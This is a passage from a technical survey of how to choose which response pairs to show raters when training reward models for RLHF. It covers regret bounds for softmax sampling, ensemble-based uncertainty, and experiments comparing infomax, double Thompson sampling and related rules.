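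The running example also shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose D's true reward is 3 but its score is 0, and each round reveals the reward of one softmax draw. At τ = 1, regret grows by 0.65 per round and D first appears after about 14 rounds on average, so regret reaches about 9 before there is any evidence of the error. At τ = 0.25, regret grows by about 1 per round and D takes about 3,100 rounds to appear, so regret reaches about 3,100.

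The bound describes how regret grows but is far too loose to predict its size. With the constants in the proof, five candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on regret per round stays above 1, the full range of the reward, for about 310,000 rounds at τ = 1 and about 10¹⁵ rounds at τ = 0.1.

The corresponding bound for an optimistic rule replaces exp(2/τ) log T with the eluder dimension. If that dimension is 1,000 and there are a million rounds, plug-in sampling has the better guarantee when τ is above about 0.47. Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and 5,000 rounds, varying τ from 2 down to 0.0005. Plug-in sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic rule at high and moderate temperatures. At lower temperatures, it tended to get stuck on poor responses, and the optimistic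 rule had lower regret. The simulation revealed rewards directly, so it tested the effect of temperature but not learning from comparisons.

### Why a softmax target is easier to learn than the best response

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh give a general explanation for the log T rate. They call the task of learning to sample from the softmax of an unknown reward the tilted sampling problem. Because the objective J is flat around its peak, a small error in the scores costs only its square. If eᵢ is the error in candidate i's score, then for small errors

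$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{2\tau}$$

where the variance is over draws from the softmax. In the running example at τ = 1, overrating A by 0.1 costs 0.0012 per round, and overrating it by 0.2 costs four times as much. A rule that seeks the single best response can lose almost the full 0.1, if the error lifts A above a response that is slightly less than 0.1 better.

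Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t observations. Over T rounds, the sum of 1/√t grows like √T, while the sum of the squares, 1/t, grows like log T. For 10,000 rounds, the sums are about 200 and 10, respectively.

The same paper compares three scores that could be used in the softmax. In the table, C is the reward range and K measures how complex the reward functions are. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

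| Rule | Score in the softmax | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in sampling | Current estimate | (K/τ) exp(C/τ) |
| Upper confidence sampling | Highest reward consistent with the data | The smaller of K/τ and √(KT) |
| Thompson sampling for sampling | Reward from one randomly drawn plausible reward function | The smaller of K/τ and √(KT), averaged over possible true rewards |

Optimism removes the exponential factor because it raises the probability of the responses that plug-in sampling might neglect. If the data so far allow D's reward to be anywhere from 0 to 3 and the other rewards are well known, upper confidence sampling scores D at 3 and shows it on 61% of draws at τ = 1. If D turns out to be poor, its upper limit soon falls. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh assume that the learner sees noisy rewards directly. It is still unknown whether any rule could improve on these bounds.

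Squared errors also reduce the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. Zhao and colleagues were the first to prove that getting within ε of the best regularised value takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² of earlier analyses. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 100 labels instead of 10,000. Their matching lower bound is proportional to the smaller of 1/(τε) and 1/ε², so the saving appears only when ε is below τ. At a very low temperature, the KL penalty therefore makes learning easier only if the developer is aiming for very high accuracy.

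### Coverage that improves with each update

The argument so far uses a worst-case ratio between softmaxes, which stays the same in every round. But as the reward estimate improves, the sampling distribution should move closer to its target and its samples should become more useful. Kim and colleagues prove this for a version of DPO in which each round collects n comparisons between responses from the latest model, then refits the model to that batch.

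They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let ρₖ be the error in the fitted weights after round k, in units of τ. Let κ(ρ) be the worst feature coverage coefficient of any model whose weights are within ρ of the target's. Then

$$\rho_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c\,\kappa(\rho_k)}{n}$$

where c depends on the number of features and the reward range, and also contains a logarithmic factor. A smaller error means better coverage, which makes the next error smaller still.

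Suppose c = 1, the initial error is 3 and κ(ρ) = exp(2ρ), the crudest upper bound the paper allows. The coverage coefficient then starts at 403. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the error falls to 0.64, 0.06 and 0.034 over three rounds. It cannot go below about 0.032 with batches of that size, because sampling noise remains even with perfect coverage. Reaching 0.034 using only the base model's outputs would take about 358,000 comparisons instead of 3,000.

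The guarantee requires the number of comparisons per round, n, to exceed a multiple of the base model's coverage coefficient κ₀. With n = 40, the formula gives an error of 3.2 after the first update, which is no better than the initial error, so the model may never start to improve.

Reaching an error of ε with fixed data from the base model takes on the order of κ₀/ε² comparisons, where κ₀ is larger when initial coverage is worse. With repeated updates, the total is the larger of κ₀ log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is the largest possible size of the weights. Poor initial coverage therefore increases only the logarithmic term. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers may benefit from larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when they want precision.

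They also show how to remove the dependence on κ₀ by drawing half the responses in each round from the current model and the other half from a fixed distribution designed to vary all the features as evenly as possible. Two rounds are then enough. This method is a more careful version of mixing in random pairs, but designing the distribution requires working through the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for text.

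### When the base model rarely writes the best response

The minimum batch size reflects a limit that no amount of clever fitting can remove. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, consider a problem with only two possible responses, in which the base model hardly ever writes the better one. Online DPO draws both responses from the current model and has no exploration bonus. For any τ below about 0.087, they construct a case in which, with a probability that does not shrink as τ falls, every model it produces for the first

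$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the optimum. That is 259 rounds at τ = 0.02 and about 134,000 at τ = 0.01. The better response simply never comes up, so nobody can prefer it.

This is consistent with the log T theorems, which hold at any fixed τ and contain the exponential in their constants, but it shows that the exponential factor does arise in some problems. According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations of DPO and related methods set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. A developer selecting from a candidate pool can use a higher temperature for collecting labels than for training, but the theorems don't cover this case because they use one τ for both.

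Xie and colleagues add a bonus to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of responses the base model already produces, and so pushes the model towards unfamiliar ones. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ from the number of labels. It does not make the good responses cheap to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that any method that can only sample from its models must, in the worst case, generate a number of responses proportional to at least

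$$\min\{\text{largest density ratio of } \pi^* \text{ to } \pi_0,\; e^{R_{\max}/\tau}\}$$

where R_max is the reward range. Without deliberate exploration, the same lower bound applies to the number of labels. An uncertainty bonus can therefore spare people from reading thousands of useless comparisons, but a program still has to generate the responses. This trade is usually worthwhile, since human labels cost much more than samples.

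### When one response almost always wins

A separate exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and would remain even if every response were sampled often. Lopsided comparisons provide little information, because making a clear winner even better hardly changes how often it wins.

| Reward gap | Losses per million comparisons | Losses per million if the gap grows by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119,000 | 47,000 |
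| 5 | 6,700 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 |

At a reward gap of 10, people would need to make tens of thousands of comparisons before they preferred the lower-reward output even once. The number of labels needed to measure a gap of R therefore grows roughly as exp(R).

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the base model is a poor source for the second response, although the theorems of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use it. Once the trained model is much better than the base model, it wins nearly every comparison, so the comparisons do little to distinguish its best responses from one another.

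The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, one response comes from the model in training and the other from a fixed opponent. The first opponent is the base model, and each later one is the model produced by the previous stage. The training objective includes a bonus for high predicted win rates against the opponent, which favours responses that might beat it. Even against a weak opponent, a stage can produce a model that is better by a constant amount, because winning clearly more than half the time requires only a modest gap in reward. After enough stages, the opponent is close to the best response. The logistic function is steep there, so differences in reward produce clear differences in win rate.

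SE-POPO needs on the order of R_max⁷/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the best response's reward. It was the first method with a bound that does not grow exponentially with the reward range. Ignoring all other factors, however, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21. At a reward gap that large, the better response would lose about once in two billion comparisons. If the comparison is with exp(2R_max) instead, R_max⁷ is smaller once R_max exceeds about 6.6. The idea of updating the opponent is probably more useful than the bound.

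Chen and colleagues tested that idea separately by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO and labels from a reward model. In one version, both responses in each pair came from the current model. In the other, one came from the current model and one from the initial model. After the second round, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time, but average reward was higher when both responses came from the current model (−3.35 against −4.09). After the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively. This fits the theory, because models of different quality can have similar win rates against a weak opponent.

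Optimistic rules can also fail if they pair responses badly. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe a case with one good response and two bad ones, in which the bonus depends on how uncertain each response's reward is relative to the good one. If the good response is not sampled early, the rule keeps sampling the two bad ones because their rewards are uncertain, and compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. When the reward range is 1 and τ = 0.1, the rule has at least a 16% chance of losing at least half a unit per round for about 11,000 rounds.

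In a second case, the base model almost always writes a response with a reward of 0, and two rare alternatives have rewards of R and R − 2. If the second response is drawn from the base model, both alternatives win nearly every comparison, so the rule may take time exponential in R to learn which alternative is better.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model. Their regret bound has no exponential factor, but it grows like T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), or about T^0.52 at τ = 0.1, which is much faster than log T. They prove it only for a fixed list of responses with no prompts.

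In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend SE-POPO with a bonus for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly. The bonus size called for by the theory still grows roughly exponentially with the reward scale, so in practice they set it from the typical uncertainty of past pairs.

### Assumptions that fail with people

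Most of these theorems assume realisability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward function. This is doubtful for any real reward model, and even more so when people disagree about what makes a response good. If it cannot, the squared errors no longer shrink towards zero and regret can grow in proportion to T. The log T rate then describes only early learning, before the error that the reward model cannot remove dominates.

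The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single set of scores explains every choice, which is false for the Chatbot Arena votes because they contain cycles of preference. The theorems of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have versions for general preferences, which assume only that each response has a fixed probability of beating each other response. The target becomes a distribution that no other distribution can beat on average after both are penalized for their KL divergence from the base model. In the bound, exp(2/τ) becomes exp(3/τ), with τ now in units of win probability, so the factor is 20 at τ = 1 and 403 at τ = 0.5. These versions allow for cycles and inconsistent answers, but the learned model would still prefer fluent errors if hurried readers chose them.

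The assumption that rewards are bounded fails when one response nearly always wins, as with a question that has a single correct answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100%. Careless answers partly hide this problem by shrinking the fitted gaps. If people answer at random 10% of the time, no response wins more than 95% of comparisons, so the fitted gap need not exceed about 2.9. General preference models don't need the assumption because they use win probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

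The theorems also assume exact sampling from the tilted distribution, whereas a developer usually selects from a pool of N candidates. The pool helps in one respect, because selection then raises the probability of any response at most N-fold and lowers it by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). The probabilities that two selection rules assign to a response can therefore differ by at most a factor of N exp(1/τ). With 16 candidates and τ = 0.1, that is about 350,000 instead of 5 × 10⁸. However, the other steps of the proof rely on the exact softmax, so one cannot simply substitute the smaller number into the regret bound.

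## Experiments comparing softmax selection with selection by uncertainty

The softmax rule doesn't account for how uncertain each predicted reward is. B and C both have a predicted reward of 1, so at τ = 1 the rule shows each of them on 20% of draws. Suppose people have already compared thousands of responses like B, while C is a kind of answer that nobody has labelled. Another comparison involving B would hardly change its score, but one involving C could show that C is the best or worst response in the pool. A rule that accounted for this uncertainty could direct its labels to C.

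### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. The members come to agree about familiar kinds of response and keep some of their random differences about unfamiliar ones. Their average serves as the predicted reward, and the standard deviation of their scores measures how uncertain it is. For example, five members might score the four candidates like this:

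| Member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |

Training many complete language models would take a lot of compute, so the members of an ensemble usually share one. Dwaracherla and colleagues ran each response through Gemini Nano once and passed the resulting embedding to ten small neural networks, each with two layers of 128 units. Using more than ten networks improved results very little.

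The disagreement is useful only if it reflects missing data, and two penalties in training help with this. The first discourages each member from moving far from its starting weights, since otherwise the members could converge on the same scores even where there are no labels. The second keeps scores centred around zero, so that members that predict the same answer to every comparison do not seem to disagree just because one scores everything higher. Melikidze and colleagues used both penalties and weakened the first as labels accumulated.

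*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating reward uncertainty and found that the size and initial weights of the underlying language model affected quality most. Most earlier studies started from a general-purpose model and could have done better with one already tuned to predict rewards.

An uncertain score is different from an unpredictable answer. A fair coin and a coin with either two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but only with the second coin can you tell from the first toss how every later toss will land. Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart requires checking predictions of several answers together. When Dwaracherla and colleagues did this, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting groups of related choices.

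### Double Thompson sampling and infomax

Double Thompson sampling looks for two responses that could each be the best in the pool:

1. Pick a member of the ensemble at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a member at random again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both are the same response, repeat step 2, up to 30 times. If that fails, choose the second response at random.

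In the table, three members rank A first and two rank C first, so the rule almost always compares A with C. The softmax at τ = 1 shows that pair 36% of the time, just as often as it shows A with B.

Infomax looks for the comparison whose outcome the members disagree about most:

1. For every pair, calculate each member's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first response.
2. Calculate the variance of those probabilities across the ensemble.
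3. Show the pair with the largest variance.

Here the variance is 0.115 for B–C, 0.098 for A–C, 0.084 for C–D and zero for the other pairs, so infomax compares B with C. This is a good way to learn C's score, but it does not directly test whether C is better than A. Infomax and double Thompson sampling differ more if D is the uncertain response and no member scores it above 1.5. Infomax must still choose a pair containing D, because all other pairs have zero variance, whereas double Thompson sampling would show D only when it fell back on a random second response.

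A softmax draw is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each candidate's estimated reward and choosing the highest total, and the noise has the same standard deviation, 1.28τ, for every candidate. Thompson sampling replaces that noise with the ensemble's disagreement about each candidate, which in the example is zero for B and large for C.

Ensemble members also tend to disagree in the same way about similar responses. Softmax selection adds separate noise to each paraphrase's score, so four versions of A get four chances to be selected. A single ensemble member gives all four nearly the same score, so the extra copies add little to A's chance of ranking first. Double Thompson sampling can still pair two paraphrases if different members rank different wordings first. Infomax avoids such pairs because every member predicts a nearly even choice between them.

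One example from Asghari and colleagues is a reading-comprehension question about a 1933 American order against hoarding gold. The two responses in the lowest-variance pair were almost identical sentences. The responses in the highest-variance pair reached the same conclusion, but one explained the economics and the other quoted the article.

### The first direct test

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared random selection, softmax selection, infomax and double Thompson sampling on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each rule selected two of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each prompt, in batches of 32 pairs. The team used a simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It matched 75.5% of people's choices on held-out helpfulness data. It drew its answers at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and on average it had a 62% chance of giving the same answer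 twice about the same pair.

To measure progress, the team used each learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared the chosen responses with ordinary Gemini Nano responses. The results were averages over five runs.

The team tried many selection rules that use a single reward estimate. Softmax selection did best among them, and it also did better than random selection. The team tested it at temperatures of 0, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Low temperatures worked best, and very high ones performed like random selection, as expected from the formula.

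Always including the top scorer and drawing only the second response from the softmax was no better, and neither was using two different temperatures. This is evidence against using wide-gap pairs, which did well in several studies of direct preference optimisation. But those studies mostly measured how well pairs train a language model, whereas this one measured how well they train a reward model to find the best response in a pool.

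Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that random selection reached with 30,000, and its advantage grew with more labels. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining the scores of responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

The ensemble itself is probably not the main reason for the advantage over softmax selection. Averaging ten sets of scores can make the final choice more accurate, which could explain some of the advantage, but the ensemble predicted individual choices no better than the single model, and infomax had an ensemble too.

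Training the reward models on only the most recent 3,200 labels may also have hurt low-temperature softmax selection. If a selection rule stopped showing some kind of response, its labels would drop out of the training data after 100 batches, and the scores of those responses could drift without correction.

### How a wrong score can persist

Under softmax selection, the reward model's errors affect the data that would correct them. A response that the model underrates is seldom selected, so it gets few labels that could raise its score, and the next batch is likely to leave it out again.

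If only one member of a ten-member ensemble ranks a response first, double Thompson sampling will make it the first choice in 10% of queries, however low its average score. A low-temperature softmax would almost never show that response if its average score put it in the middle of a pool of 100.

Dwaracherla and colleagues examined a prompt from the evaluation set and two responses, the first of which the simulated rater preferred 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with softmax selection still predicted that the second response was more likely to win. The model trained with double Thompson sampling had at times made the same prediction, but the upper end of its uncertainty range for the first response's chance of winning stayed above 50%, and it eventually predicted that the first was more likely to win.

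The rater never labelled this prompt during training, so the correction must have come from comparisons on other prompts. This single example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common such errors are, and the two responses differ by only about 0.3 units of reward. The win rates across 2,048 prompts are much stronger evidence that using uncertainty helped.

### Updating the language model at the same time

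In the 2024 experiment, the language model that wrote the candidates never changed. Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model while collecting labels. They compared four methods:

| Method | Language model that writes the responses | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model throughout | Two ordinary samples |
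| Periodic | Replaced every 25,600 choices | Two ordinary samples |
| Online | Updated every 64 choices | Two of 16 samples, at random |
| Information-directed | Updated every 64 choices | The infomax pair among 16 samples |

The ensemble had 100 members. Each one added the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. The first kept its random starting weights, and the second learned from the labels. The second network can learn to cancel the first on familiar responses, so the members agree there, but the random part remains on unfamiliar responses, so the members disagree. These networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

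With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing better pairs. The first three methods all use random pairs, so the differences among them reflect fresher responses and more frequent updates. Only the comparison between online and information-directed training shows the effect of selecting by uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-based selection both brought large gains.

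Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which made the language model slightly more likely to repeat the responses it was training on. Some of the advantage over offline training therefore depends on this change, which is unrelated to selection.

The team's larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving with a million labels, is an extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 200,000 labels, and the team fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

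$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where a and b differ between methods. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed labels grows as n raised to the ratio of the two b values. Going from 200,000 offline labels at n = 20,000 to a billion at n = 1,000,000 implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, which the data cannot confirm.

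The experiment shows that infomax beats random selection when the language model keeps changing. It did not include a softmax arm, though, and softmax selection might have produced some of the same gain.

### Why infomax may suit a changing language model

Infomax performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, yet Asghari and colleagues chose it two years later. Their reasons are uncertain because they developed their methods by trial and error and did not publish a comparison of the two rules. Several differences between the experiments could explain the choice.

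The most important difference is probably that the language model improved during data collection in 2026. In 2024, all 100 candidates came from the same unimproved model, so infomax could keep selecting its poor responses indefinitely. In 2026, training made poor responses less common, so even a rule that ignores quality would choose from mostly relevant candidates. The 2026 pool also had 16 candidates instead of 100, so it contained fewer extreme responses.

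In 2024, the reward model only had to identify the best response in a pool, but in 2026 the language model also learned from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The reward model's errors in scoring poor responses could therefore affect training, and infomax is better suited to correcting those errors.

Better uncertainty estimates may have helped too. The 2026 ensemble was ten times larger than the 2024 one, and training on the labels updated the shared language model beneath the reward networks, whereas that model stayed fixed in 2024. More reliable estimates should help a rule that always chooses the pair with the highest variance, because it can be misled by any pair whose variance is overestimated.

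### When double Thompson sampling does worse than random selection

Melikidze and colleagues compared pairing rules using candidate responses from 30 language models, with another model as the judge. They used an ensemble of 20 to estimate uncertainty. The table shows, for four collections of prompts, the reward models' gains on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model recognises good responses.

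| Rule | UltraFeedback (60,000) | Skywork (80,000) | Both combined (140,000) | Tulu 3 (272,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| Infomax | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.383 |

DeltaUCB, the team's own rule, scores one response at the top of its plausible range and the other at the bottom, then picks the pair with the highest predicted chance that the first beats the second. The chosen pairs therefore either have a large gap in quality or could plausibly have one.

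Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on all four collections, although the difference on Skywork was negligible. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, its preferred responses to the UltraFeedback prompts averaged 4.86 and its rejected ones 4.58. The rule found excellent responses, but the labels contained few bad ones. For DeltaUCB, the averages were 4.71 and 2.11.

Infomax, by contrast, often chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. Its labels were useful for reward models on three of the four collections but poor for direct preference optimisation, where the average gain on the UltraFeedback prompts was 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs.

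These results are compatible with those of Dwaracherla and colleagues because the tests measured different abilities. Choosing the best of 100 similar candidates requires fine distinctions among good responses, the kind raters make under double Thompson sampling. RewardBench 2 tests broader knowledge of what separates good responses from bad ones.

The two versions of double Thompson sampling also drew scores differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues took all the scores from one ensemble member, whereas Melikidze and colleagues drew each response's score separately and uniformly from its plausible range. Drawing scores separately ignores that the errors of similar responses tend to be correlated.

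Active selection also saved far fewer labels for reward models than for direct preference optimisation. It needed about 40,000 labels to match the result from the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. Even the gain for reward models is uncertain, because DeltaUCB's average gain in a separate test with five random seeds was 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison. The settings may have differed, since the team tuned them separately for the two uses. Again, no arm used the softmax.

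### Asking only when the winner is in doubt

A very uncertain reward gap may not need another label if the likely winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a rule on this observation. For each pair, they estimate the reward gap Δr̂ and a margin of error w, and choose the pair with the largest value of

$$w - |\Delta \hat r|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 and another has a gap of 0.2 ± 0.6. The first pair has a value of −0.5, since even its lowest plausible gap is positive. The second has a value of 0.4 because its winner is unclear, so the rule selects it. The version of infomax that Melikidze and colleagues used would select the first pair, because its predicted win rate could be from 62% to 97%, while the second pair's could be from 40% to 69%.

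Zhao and Jun give an example in which their rule needs far fewer labels than a rule that always selects the least certain property. Each of d pairs tests a different property. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. Selecting the least certain property takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because the rule keeps requesting labels for all d properties until it has resolved the hardest one. Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 properties and ε = 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

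The experiments tested the rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A Gemma model with two billion parameters supplied fixed embeddings, and a linear reward model learned from batches of 50 labels. On average over 50 runs, the rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, including random selection.

Two of the alternatives show why it helps to combine uncertainty with the estimated gap. A standard design that aims to reduce overall uncertainty did well early but then improved slowly. A rule that chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but nearly caught up. Early estimates of the gap are unreliable, so it makes sense to reduce uncertainty first and concentrate on close pairs later.

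The team also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices, and by both models' scores the new rule did better on average than every alternative. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment again did not test softmax selection, and the rule chose among existing pairs instead of forming pairs from a candidate pool.

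### Simulated raters and the cost of uncertainty

Of these four studies, only Zhao and Jun's used human labels to compare selection rules, and those labels already existed. In the other three, the labels came from a model. The two Google studies also used the same simulated rater to grade the results, so their win rates measure how well the system learned that rater's preferences.

Simulated preference labels can be as noisy as human ones, but their errors are simpler. In the Google studies, the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward models assumed. People make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a fluent answer with a hidden error. Every member of an ensemble would learn the same mistake from the same labels, and their agreement would make the wrong score look certain. The ensemble's uncertainty would then not lead infomax or double Thompson sampling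 to test that score.

An ensemble needs only modest computation when its members share a language model. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that choosing pairs and updating the ensemble took 32 GPU-hours, compared with 600 for writing the responses and another 600 for judging all of them. The selector that Oh and colleagues found to be about 20 times slower than random selection did not use an ensemble, so its speed is little guide to the speed of these rules.

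Selection by uncertainty may require more tuning than softmax selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues adjusted how much the ensemble members initially differed, and Melikidze and colleagues tuned three settings separately for each uncertainty-aware rule. A team using simulated raters can repeat the whole experiment for every setting, but with human raters each repetition needs new human labels, because different settings lead to different pairs. Softmax selection has fewer settings, although testing each temperature also requires new labels, and the effect of a given temperature depends on the reward scale.

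### Whether the results support an entropy bonus

The experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues supports the reward term of the softmax objective much better than the entropy bonus. Selection by predicted reward beat random selection, but the best temperatures were low, where the entropy bonus has little effect. If the scores in a pool of 100 responses followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best response would lead the second-best by about 0.36 on average. At τ = 0.1, a gap of that size makes the best response 37 times as likely as the second-best to be drawn first. At τ = 0.01, the rule would nearly always show the top two.

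Low temperatures probably worked because variety came from other sources. Each query had a new prompt and 100 new candidates, and the reward model changed after every batch, so the top two responses were not always the same kind. Each query also required two different responses, so the rule could not show only the highest-scoring one.

The experiment leaves open whether an entropy bonus can be useful. The temperatures were mostly a factor of ten or more apart, so the team could have missed a useful value between 0.1 and 1. The final test also depended only on finding the best response in a pool, whereas a developer who uses reinforcement learning needs a reward model that stays accurate as the language model changes. Errors about responses that now seem poor could matter more in that case. Random selection's respectable results on RewardBench 2 suggest that variety has some value for this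 purpose.

Still, double Thompson sampling's large advantage over the best-tuned softmax suggests that exploration should depend on the reward model's uncertainty. Softmax selection can take this into account by adding an uncertainty bonus to each score, as in upper confidence sampling. In the five-member example, a bonus of one standard deviation raises C's score from 1 to 2.7. At τ = 1, this increases C's share of draws from 20% to 57% and reduces B's to 10%.

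Such a bonus made little difference in the small simulation by Wu and colleagues. None of the four studies that compared selection rules on text added one to softmax selection, so they don't show how much of double Thompson sampling's advantage the bonus would recover.
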